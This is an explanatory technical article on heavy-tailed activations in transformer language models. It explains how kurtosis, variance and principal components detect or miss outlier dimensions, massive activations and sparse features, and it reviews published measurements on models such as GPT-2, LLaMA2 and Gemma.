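# Heavy-tailed activations, outlier dimensions and massive activations in language models

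## Hidden states, variance and kurtosis

A transformer language model is a neural network that computes, at each point in a text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. To do this, it produces a great many intermediate values, called activations. Most are close to zero, but a few are much larger than expected from a bell curve with the same variance. A distribution with such extremes is called heavy-tailed. The extremes make it harder to store activations in few bits, because one huge value makes the rounding of the small values around it less accurate. Researchers who study what models represent also want to know which extremes carry meaning and which are by-products of architecture and training.

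### From tokens to the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the token's hidden state, and each position in the list is a channel. The token "cat" has one number in channel 7, and "channel 7" by itself refers to the column of these numbers across all tokens.

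The hidden states then pass through a stack of blocks of two alternating types. An attention block moves information between tokens. For each token $t$ it computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, all by matrix multiplication, and compares the query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones:

$$a_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s$$

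$d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights $a_{ts}$ are positive and sum to one. Several heads do this in parallel with different matrices, and a final matrix turns their combined results into the block's output. A feed-forward block works on each token separately. It maps the hidden state to a wider vector, typically three or four times as long, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to $d$ channels through a matrix called the down-projection.

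Neither type of block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write for the Llama family of models as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathcal{F}_i(\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

with $\mathcal{F}_i$ standing for the $i$-th block. The name for this running sum, the residual stream, comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Since the only operation on it is addition, a value that one block puts into a channel stays there until some later block adds its negative.

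RMSNorm rescales the hidden state before a block uses it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector; they argued that models can do without the subtraction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use it. The formula is

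$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j}{\operatorname{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \operatorname{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}$$

where $\gamma_j$ is a learned scale for channel $j$. Take a hidden state with four channels, $h = (1, -1, 3, 5)$, and set every $\gamma_j$ to 1. The squares are 1, 1, 9 and 25, their average is 9, and the root mean square is 3. The block receives $(0.33, -0.33, 1, 1.67)$.

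If the 5 is changed to 500, the root mean square rises to about 250, and the block receives roughly $(0.004, -0.004, 0.012, 2.00)$. The first three channels still hold 1, −1 and 3 in the residual stream, but they are close to zero in the block's input. A different token with hidden state $(-2, 4, 1, 500)$ would give the block almost the same input. So one very large value shrinks the rest of its vector in the input to every block for as long as it stays in the stream.

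Large values in particular channels are also odd because a channel should be no more special than any other direction in the stream. Every block takes its input from the stream through one matrix and returns its output through another, so rotating the whole stream and applying the opposite rotation to the matrices would leave the model's function unchanged. This holds with RMSNorm too, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves, and $\gamma$ can be folded into the matrix that follows, as Sun and colleagues note. Features, which are directions in activation space that stand for properties the model uses, such as "this token names a place", likewise need not line up with channels. If the channels do differ statistically from randomly chosen directions, the model has a privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) set out to explain this in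 *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

### Variance, covariance and principal components

Suppose one runs a model on some text, stops at one layer, and writes the hidden states of $n$ tokens into a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel. Let $h_{tj}$ be the entry for token $t$ and channel $j$, and $\mu_j$ the mean of column $j$. The variance of the channel is

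$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(h_{tj}-\mu_j)^2$$

the average squared distance from the channel's own mean. The covariance matrix extends this to pairs of channels:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(h_t-\mu)(h_t-\mu)^{\top}$$

Its entry $C_{jk}$ measures how far channels $j$ and $k$ rise and fall together, and its diagonal holds the variances. If one leaves out the subtraction of the mean, the result is the uncentred second moment,

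$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t h_t^{\top} = C + \mu\mu^{\top}$$

which measures how large the values are, whether or not they change. The difference is easy to overlook and matters a good deal. A channel that equals 20 on every token has a variance of zero and an uncentred second moment of 400.

Nothing limits variance to channels. Along any direction $v$ of length one it is $v^{\top} C v$, and the first principal component, PC1, is the direction that makes this quantity largest:

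$$\text{PC1} = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} v^{\top} C v$$

PC1 is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of $C$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along its component. PC1 "explains" 40% of the variance if $\lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i = 0.4$. If the eigenvectors are computed from $M$ instead of $C$, the leading one may mostly reflect the direction of the mean.

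These summaries are all second moments, which are averages over tokens of squared activations or of products of two activations. Channels with very different distributions can have the same second moment. For example, suppose one channel is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and another is 0 on 99 tokens out of 100 and $+10$ or $-10$ with equal probability on the remaining one. Both have mean 0 and variance 1.

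### Kurtosis

The usual statistic for telling two such channels apart is kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from rare values far from the mean. The coin-toss channel has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, and the rarely active channel has a kurtosis of 100. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3 at any variance, so many authors subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis. The terms are not used consistently. *Interchangeability between factor analysis, logistic IRT, and normal ogive IRT*, a psychometrics paper, subtracts 3 in its formula but calls the result "kurtosis". Readers also often think kurtosis measures how pointed a distribution is, which *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application*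 describes as not strictly true. A high kurtosis does not show that the tail follows a power law.

Kurtosis doesn't depend on the scale of the values, so multiplying them all by a thousand leaves it unchanged. For $n$ values, its maximum is $n - 2 + 1/(n-1)$, which it reaches when all the values but one are equal. A kurtosis of 1,000 is therefore possible with 4,000 values but not with 100, so comparisons between models of different widths need some care.

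Papers that report "kurtosis" don't all compute it over the same set of numbers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) use the $d$ channel values of a single token as the sample. Elhage and colleagues do the same in their work on privileged bases, reasoning that if every feature lies in a random direction, its values across the channels resemble draws from a Gaussian. A sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the average kurtosis across a token's channels should be 3. A higher value means that some channels stand out. However, a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because it could also arise in one if the features themselves had Gaussian activations.

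*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes kurtosis for each channel across many tokens, which measures whether the channel has rare large values. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) uses both axes. It first computes the root mean square of each channel over all tokens, $s_j = \sqrt{M_{jj}}$, and then takes the ratio of the fourth moment of these $d$ numbers to their squared second moment, without centring. The result ranges from 1, when all channels are equally large, to $d$, when one channel is far larger than the rest. One can also compute the kurtosis over tokens of the values $v^{\top}h_t$ along any direction $v$, which is the natural choice for features.

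### Three kinds of extreme value

The table below shows invented values for eight tokens and five channels at one layer. The last column gives each token's projection onto the direction of a feature that responds to place names, calculated as 0.6 times channel 3 plus 0.8 times channel 4.

| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 | Place-name feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
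| The | 21 | 2000 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| cat | 19 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| slept | 20 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| in | 20 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Paris | 19 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| all | 21 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| day | 20 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| . | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.0 |

Channel 1 is an outlier dimension, a channel whose values are unusually large on many or most tokens. It appears in the table as a column of large values.

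The 2000 in channel 2 is a massive activation, a single value at one token and one channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and loosely define it as a value with a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. The median magnitude in the table is 1, so the 2000 meets both conditions. Massive activations in real models can also reach the thousands. "The" is a spike token, a token whose hidden state contains massive activations. The paper distinguishes massive activations from an outlier dimension, which is a vector with one value for each token, most of them expected to be large.

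The reading of 5.0 at "Paris" is unusual because it is not visible in any single channel. The token's entries of 3 and 4 are slightly high for their columns but far below every value in channel 1. The token stands out only along the right direction, where it reads 5.0 and the other tokens read 0.2 or less in absolute value. A feature like this is rarely active but strong when it is. *ICA Lens* (2026) lists a particular token, a surface form and a short phrase as typical triggers for such directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that these directions should be heavy-tailed. By the central limit theorem, the many other features active at the same time add up to roughly Gaussian interference, and a real feature's heavier tail distinguishes it from this interference.

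The word "outlier" can refer to any of these, though papers on features more often say "sparse" or "heavy-tailed". Papers on quantization, the rounding of numbers to a small set of levels, use several names for the first two patterns. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) contrasts "systematic" with "massive" outliers, *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) contrasts "normal" with "massive" ones, and *OScaR* (2026) contrasts "channel-wise" with "token-wise" ones. The location studied also varies between these papers. *OScaR* finds its channel-wise outliers mainly in keys and queries, not in the residual stream. In *Privileged Bases*, Elhage and colleagues call any single value above 6 in magnitude an "outlier". In the invented table, nine entries meet that rule: all eight in channel 1 and the 2000. The rule misses "Paris". The patterns can also share a channel. Kaul and colleagues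 describe channels in GPT-2 that are large at every position and most extreme at the first.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The term describes attention weights rather than activation values. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2023) attributes sinks to the softmax, whose weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a token that receives high attention is a sink only if it also carries little information.

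With the formulas above, the columns of the table come out as follows.

| Column | Variance | Uncentred second moment | Kurtosis over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (outlier dimension) | 0.5 | 400.5 | 2.0 |
| Channel 2 (one massive activation) | 437,501 | 500,001 | 6.1 |
| Place-name feature | 2.8 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Channel 5 (ordinary) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The outlier dimension has lower variance than the ordinary channel because its values are large but steady. Outlier dimensions whose values change greatly from token to token would have high variance. PC1 points almost exactly along channel 2 and explains more than 99.99% of the variance, because of a single token. Kurtosis over tokens detects the place-name feature but gives it nearly the same score as the massive activation, and it cannot exceed about 6.1 with only eight tokens. The root mean square of channel 2 is about 707, even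 though seven of its eight entries are 1 or less in magnitude.

These numbers are all correct, but each measures something narrower than the word "outlier" suggests. Published results on extreme activations rely on one or another of them, so interpreting such a result requires knowing which of the three patterns its statistic detects (the tall column, the single huge value or the rare strong feature) and which it hides or mislabels.

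## What kurtosis records and covariance omits

### A rare feature with the variance of noise

For a feature that only switches on and off, one can calculate the kurtosis from how often it is on. Let the feature equal 1 on a fraction $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. It lies $1-p$ above the mean when it is on and $p$ below the mean when it is off, so its fourth central moment is

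$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4 = p(1-p)\left[1-3p(1-p)\right]$$

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis:

$$\gamma = \frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

The excess kurtosis is 5.1 for a feature that is on for a tenth of the tokens, 95 for a hundredth and 995 for a thousandth. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a softmax that puts all its weight on one of $d$ options, where $p = 1/d$.

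Shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the $p = 0.001$ feature equals about −0.03 on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and 31.6 on the remaining one. A standard Gaussian has the same mean and variance, but its excess kurtosis is 0 and its chance of exceeding 31.6 is below $10^{-200}$. If one channel holds the feature and another holds independent Gaussian noise, their covariance matrix is the identity. Every direction in the plane of the two channels has variance 1, so none stands out as PC1. The excess kurtosis, however, is 995 along the feature, 249 halfway between the two channels and 0 along the noise.

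About 99.9% of this feature's variance comes from the 0.1% of tokens where it is on. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies excess kurtosis to weights instead of activations. It converts a feed-forward unit's weights into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a high kurtosis over these scores means the unit acts strongly on only a few tokens. Kurtosis can't show whether the unit promotes or suppresses those tokens, because fourth powers are never negative, so the paper uses skewness, the third standardized moment, to tell. For the same reason, a feature that is *off* for one token in 1,000 also has an excess kurtosis of 995. The two features differ in skewness, which is 31.6 for the rarely active one and −31.6 for the rarely inactive one.

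The formula also gives an excess kurtosis of 0 for a feature that is on for about 21% of tokens, even though the feature takes only two values and looks nothing like a Gaussian. Between 21% and 79%, the excess is negative. Kurtosis therefore picks out rare features and can miss more common ones.

Estimating kurtosis takes a lot of text. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the $p = 0.001$ feature has a 37% chance of never activating. If it activates on one token, the sample's excess kurtosis is 995, and if it activates on two, it is 495. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the feature activates on about 100, give or take 10, so the estimate falls roughly between 900 and 1,100.

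### How mixing dilutes kurtosis

Few channels hold a single feature and nothing else. For two independent quantities $x$ and $y$ with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}(x+y)^4 = \mathbb{E}x^4 + 6\sigma_x^2\sigma_y^2 + \mathbb{E}y^4$$

A Gaussian with the variance of the sum has a fourth moment of $3(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2)^2$, which contains the same cross term. Subtracting it leaves a simple rule, which extends to any number of independent parts:

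$$\gamma_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i w_i^2\,\gamma_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Each part contributes its own excess kurtosis times the square of its share of the variance. Ji and colleagues prove this for the case where all parts have the same kurtosis.

Because the feature's share of the variance is squared, a tenfold smaller share gives a hundredfold smaller excess kurtosis. If the $p = 0.001$ feature supplies 10% of the variance in a channel of otherwise Gaussian noise, the channel's excess kurtosis is about 10. If it supplies 1%, the excess is about 0.1, which few people would notice. At a 10% share, the feature raises the channel by 10 standard deviations when it is active, which the noise practically never does. At a 1% share, the feature is just as sparse but raises the channel by only 3.2 standard deviations. The noise alone goes that high on about 0.08% of tokens,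 so the feature's active tokens no longer stand out.

Combining many sparse features in one channel can lower its kurtosis in the same way. If a channel is the sum of a thousand independent, equally strong features of this kind, each has a 0.001 share of the variance, and the excess kurtosis of the sum is $1{,}000 \times 0.001^2 \times 995$, or about 1. With ten thousand features it is about 0.1. A channel made up entirely of sparse features can therefore have nearly the same kurtosis as a Gaussian. With a thousand features, a histogram would still show a clearly lopsided distribution, because no features are active on 37% of tokens, one is active on another 37% and two are active on 18%. Ji and colleagues supplement kurtosis with histograms and with negentropy, the gap between a distribution's entropy and that of a Gaussian with the same covariance.

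The same rule applies inside the network whenever a matrix mixes many values into one. If $d$ independent inputs with excess kurtosis $\gamma$ enter with equal weight, the output has $\gamma/d$. A residual connection changes this, because the block's output is added to the value already in the channel. Ji and colleagues work out this case for random Gaussian weights. In a wide model, their formula comes down to

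$$\gamma_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{\gamma_{\text{old}}}{(1+m)^2}$$

where $m$ is the variance of the block's output relative to that of the old value. For $m = 0.5$, which they obtain for the common nonlinearity ReLU, one addition cuts the excess by a little over half. Mixing without the old value would cut it roughly a thousandfold in a model with a thousand channels. This explains why a residual stream can retain heavy tails. It doesn't explain why the tails grow during training, since apart from a small correction of order $1/d$ the formula never gives more kurtosis than the channel had before. The growth has to come from something the calculation leaves out, perhaps weights that have learned to write to the same few channels again and again.

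All of this assumes that features are independent, but real features often occur together. A thousand features that always activate on the same tokens act as a single feature, with an undiluted excess kurtosis of 995. Dependence can also produce heavy tails without any sparse feature. If a channel is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 on half the tokens and Gaussian with standard deviation 3 on the other half, its kurtosis over all tokens is 4.9, only because some tokens have larger hidden states than others.

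### Random directions and the value 3

The kurtosis across a single token's channels should be 3 if every feature lies in a random direction, as in the argument of Elhage and colleagues described earlier. A standard way to draw a random direction is to draw $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the vector to length one, which works because rotation doesn't change the distribution of such vectors. The entries of each feature's direction are therefore Gaussian draws, up to a common scale, and so are the entries of a hidden state that adds up several features of different strengths.

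The number of active features does not affect the kurtosis across channels here. One feature in a random direction already gives 3, whereas a channel's kurtosis over tokens came close to the Gaussian value only with thousands of sparse features. A kurtosis of 3 across channels is therefore no evidence about whether the features are sparse.

For a random direction of length one, the average is in fact $3d/(d+2)$, or 2.995 for the 1,280 channels of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied. A single token would scatter around this by about 0.14, and they average over many tokens. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3. As a check, they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations and got almost exactly 3. A rotation leaves the length of every hidden state and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix unchanged, so no summary built from those alone could distinguish the two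 sets of activations. (They also built such rotations into training, to look for the cause.)

A kurtosis of 3 can occur even with a privileged basis if the features have Gaussian activations. Elhage and colleagues think this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. But features that aren't Gaussian can also produce a kurtosis of 3. If each channel has its own on/off feature that is active on 21% of tokens, then on a typical token 21% of the channels are 1 and the rest are 0. The kurtosis across channels is then about 3, even though every feature lines up perfectly with a channel.

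### Four ways to choose the sample

Besides the three samples described earlier (the channels within a token, the tokens within a channel and the norms of the channels), one can pool all the entries of a table of activations. The statistic over channel norms also appears in He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, a version of the paper on outlier features mentioned earlier. In symbols, with $s_j$ again for the root mean square of channel $j$, it is

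$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

The table below shows all four applied to invented hidden states with 1,000 tokens and 4,096 channels. The background is independent standard Gaussian values, and each row after the first adds one thing to it.

| Added to the background | Channels within a token | Tokens within a channel | Channel norms | All entries pooled |
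|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 in one channel, at every token | 2,060 | 3 | 2,060 | 2,060 |
| 4,096 in one channel, at one token | 4,092 at that token, 3 at the others | 998 in that channel, 3 in the others | 2,650 | 2.6 million |
| A vector of length 100 in a random direction, at one token | 3 | about 3 | 1 | 3 |

Kurtosis over tokens doesn't detect the steady outlier dimension, because adding a constant to a channel doesn't change the shape of its distribution. The single massive activation produces kurtosis values from 998 to 2.6 million. Averaging the first column over all 1,000 tokens, as some papers do, would give about 7 for the massive activation.

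None of the four detects the rare feature in the last row. Its length of 100 is spread over 4,096 channels, so it adds about 1.6 to a typical entry, hardly more than the noise. Along the feature's direction, the kurtosis over tokens is 825. The variance there is 11, against 1 elsewhere, so the direction does stand out in the covariance matrix. But the matrix would look the same if the signal were Gaussian with variance 11 and present on every token.

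Pooling Gaussian channels of unequal size gives a kurtosis above 3, for the same reason as with tokens of unequal size. If all the channels have mean zero, the pooled value is exactly $3K$. A high pooled kurtosis can therefore come from differences between channels, rare values within channels, or both.

The statistic $K$ is a second-moment summary, even though it contains a fourth power. He and colleagues show that once the activations are scaled to an average square of 1, $K$ is the average squared diagonal entry of the uncentred second-moment matrix, so that matrix is enough to calculate $K$. Replacing a sparse channel with a Gaussian one of the same root mean square would not change $K$. It measures how unequal the channels are in size, which is what He and colleagues want to know, but it does not measure how often a channel is large.

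They report that subtracting the channel means first made no qualitative difference. In the invented steady channel, it would lower $K$ from 2,060 to 1. Their result therefore suggests that the large channels in the models they trained also vary a good deal from token to token.

He and colleagues also connect $K$ to the similarity between tokens. Let $X$ be the table of activations, with $n$ rows for the tokens and $d$ columns for the channels, again scaled to an average square of 1. The squared entries of $X^{\top}X$, which compares channels, have the same sum as those of $XX^{\top}$, which compares tokens:

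$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(X^{\top}X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(XX^{\top}\right)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

When all tokens have nearly the same hidden state, the right-hand side is large, so the left-hand side must be large too, though they acknowledge that $K$ itself need not be. If every entry of $X$ is 1, the tokens are identical but $K$ has its minimum of 1, and the products between different channels make up the rest of the left-hand side. The tokens are also identical if they all have the same large entry in one channel and zeros elsewhere, but then $K$ has its maximum of $d$.

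### The ceiling

For a token with 4,096 channels, the maximum kurtosis is about 4,094, or 4,091 as excess kurtosis. Adding a large value $\alpha$ to one channel of a token with standard Gaussian entries raises its kurtosis toward this maximum. The spike holds a share $w = \alpha^2/(\alpha^2+d)$ of the squared length, and when the spike is large, the kurtosis is roughly $d\,w^2$, again proportional to the square of a share. Kaul and colleagues derive the full expression, which gives the following values for $d = 4{,}096$.

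| Height of the spike | Kurtosis across channels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 64 | 1,025 |
| 100 | 2,062 |
| 1,000 | 4,061 |
| 10,000 | 4,094 |

Most of the rise in kurtosis occurs as the spike grows from 10 to a few hundred. Increasing the spike from 1,000 to 10,000 raises kurtosis by less than 1%. On this background, a value 1,000 times the median magnitude, the rough threshold for a massive activation, brings kurtosis to about 98% of its ceiling. Kurtosis can therefore show that a token has a massive activation, but it gives almost no information about the activation's size.

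Kurtosis also falls as the number of spikes increases. Two equal spikes give at most 2,046, and four give at most 1,022. If a model change halves a token's kurtosis, it may have shrunk the token's one massive activation or added a second.

Because the ceiling on kurtosis rises with width, larger models have higher kurtosis even if nothing else changes. Kaul and colleagues also make this point. Assuming a spike whose height equals the number of channels $d$, they get a kurtosis of $d - 4 + 12/d - 6/d^2$, and they expect outliers to become a bigger problem as the hidden state grows. Their measurements on four GPT-2-type models can be compared with the ceiling. The kurtosis values are averages over layers, and the percentages are calculated from those averages.

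| Channels | Ceiling | First token | Share of ceiling | Other tokens | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 510 | 313.8 | 62% | 77.9 | 15% |
| 768 | 766 | 514.9 | 67% | 141.5 | 18% |
| 1,024 | 1,022 | 820.3 | 80% | 161.8 | 16% |
| 2,048 | 2,046 | 1,656.5 | 81% | 351.9 | 17% |

For tokens after the first, kurtosis more than quadruples from the narrowest model to the widest, but its share of the ceiling shows no trend, so nearly all of the apparent growth comes from width. For the first token, the share rises from 62% to 81%. Kurtosis is close to the ceiling in layers with a massive activation and far lower in layers without one, so the rise could mean that a larger fraction of the layers contain one, not that the spikes are higher. The four models also trained for different numbers of steps, so width may not be the only cause.

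Kurtosis figures from different papers are even harder to compare. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports that kurtosis rises to 271 by layer 11 and compares this with the Gaussian value of 3. If kurtosis is computed across one token's channels, 271 is more than half the maximum in a model with 512 channels but under 7% of the maximum in a model with 4,096. Ji and colleagues report excess kurtosis of 73,998, 40,527 and 553 at three successively deeper layers of a model with 768 channels. Excess kurtosis across a single token's channels cannot exceed 763 in that model, so the first two values must come from a sample that covers many tokens, most likely the pooled activations. They could be a hundred times the highest value in Kaul and colleagues' method even if the activations were no more extreme.

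*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reports an excess kurtosis of 81 for a model with 160 million parameters, computed "per sublayer on a validation batch", a description that fits more than one of the four methods. Vemula uses kurtosis only to measure the magnitude of the outliers. To measure whether they stay in fixed channels, Vemula averages each channel's absolute value over tokens and divides the largest average by their median. This ratio is 34 in the same model. He et al. likewise report, alongside $K$, the ratio of the largest magnitude in each token to the median magnitude, averaged over tokens. The number of channels does not cap either ratio, so at least within a single token, a spike ten times as high makes the ratio about ten times as large. Adding a second spike of the same height would leave the ratio almost unchanged.

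## Where the extreme values are in trained models

The simplest way to study extreme activations is to run an unmodified trained model on some text, record its activations at every layer and look for large values. Since 2022, researchers have done this for more than a hundred checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with openly available weights.

### How outlier dimensions spread with model size

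*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) investigated why 8-bit arithmetic worked in small language models and failed in large ones. It examined ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters: four versions of GPT-2, five models Meta trained with its fairseq software, and EleutherAI's GPT-J. It counted a channel as an outlier dimension if the channel reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens.

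They measured these values at the inputs to the attention projections and to the first matrix of each feed-forward block. In a model such as GPT-2, which normalizes the hidden state before each block, most of these inputs are normalized values rather than the raw residual stream.

Dettmers and colleagues set the value threshold at 6 because rounding stopped harming the models' predictions once they kept every channel with a value of 6 or more in 16 bits. They then set the thresholds for the shares of layers and tokens so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier dimension, which is why the first row of the table matches both thresholds exactly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier dimension.

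| Model | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2, 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| fairseq, 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2, 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| fairseq, 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| fairseq, 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
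| GPT-J, 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq, 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| fairseq, 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

Between 6.0 and 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers spread from about 60% of the layers to all of them. Dettmers and colleagues call this a phase shift. But the models at these two sizes come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. In Meta's series, the same jump happens somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the series has no model between those sizes, so we can't tell how sudden it is.

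Dettmers and colleagues add that the growth looks smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size. The number of outlier dimensions never falls as perplexity improves. The share of tokens affected is much less regular (47%, 18%, 28%, 75% in the lower half of the table), so I would not rely heavily on the smooth curve.

The outliers in the larger models are also regular. On a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the 6.7-billion-parameter model produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels, and the values in each channel share the same sign. In the most common outlier channel, the middle half of the values lies between −44 and −35. These values are large in magnitude but vary little, like those of channel 1 in the invented table earlier.

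### The 2024 census of massive activations

In the 2024 paper that named massive activations, Sun and colleagues measured the residual stream itself. They ran models on short sentences and on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, a public training corpus. These are the largest magnitudes they found in one hidden state of three models, to be read against their thresholds of 100 and about 1,000 times the median:

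| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 46 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 44 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 183 | 0.3 |

LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 values of a short sentence. They are in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. If the text has neither a period nor a newline, only the two at the first token appear. LLaMA2-13B has exactly two, in channels 2100 and 4743 of the first token, whatever that token is. Mixtral's massive activations are in channels 2070 and 3398.

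The channels are fixed in every model, but the spike tokens differ. Sun and colleagues sort the models into three classes:

- **First token only:** LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- **First token and the first period or newline:** LLaMA2-7B and its chat version.
- **First token, delimiters and some words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of":** LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2. Numbers such as "2" can also join this class, but only in contexts like dates.

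The three LLaMA2 sizes each fall into a different class, so neither a model's family nor a simple trend with size predicts which of its tokens have extreme values.

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 (a layer here is an attention block plus a feed-forward block), stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In LLaMA2-13B, they first appear at layer 4. In both models they emerge within a single layer, so they don't build up gradually over many layers. Later layers don't need to regenerate them, because each block only adds to the residual stream.

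The values also hardly depend on the text. Over the 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the largest in LLaMA2-13B averages −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. These values can still dominate a channel's variance over tokens. If one token out of 4,096 has the value 2,557 in a channel and the others are near zero, the channel's variance is about 1,600.

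### No shared channels

Sun and colleagues then searched the two LLaMA2 models for outlier dimensions, using the 2022 criterion and requiring a dimension to meet it on more than 90 of the 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model. None of these dimensions contains massive activations, so a finding about one kind of extreme value doesn't automatically apply to the other.

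The criteria partly explain this. A channel that is huge at two tokens out of 4,096 is large on 0.05% of the tokens, far below the required 6%. To also qualify as an outlier dimension, it would have to exceed 6 on about 250 tokens, and the search found that channels 1415 and 2533 don't.

The result also does not show that outlier dimensions and massive activations systematically occur in different channels. Ten channels chosen at random from LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 would include neither of its two massive channels 99.5% of the time. Other models may behave differently. In GPT-2, for example, the channels that Kaul and colleagues describe combine the two patterns.

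### Which newer models depart from the pattern

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) applied the 2024 definition to 18 pretrained models. Many models are trained with a special marker at the start of every text. Sun and colleagues had left it out by default, but Owen and colleagues ran each model with and without it.

Google's Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the input starts with the beginning-of-sequence marker. The three Gemma 3 models have them either way, but they are much smaller without the marker. A survey that omitted the marker would therefore have listed the first three models as having no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo-2-7B even with the marker, although they found them in the earlier OLMo-7B.

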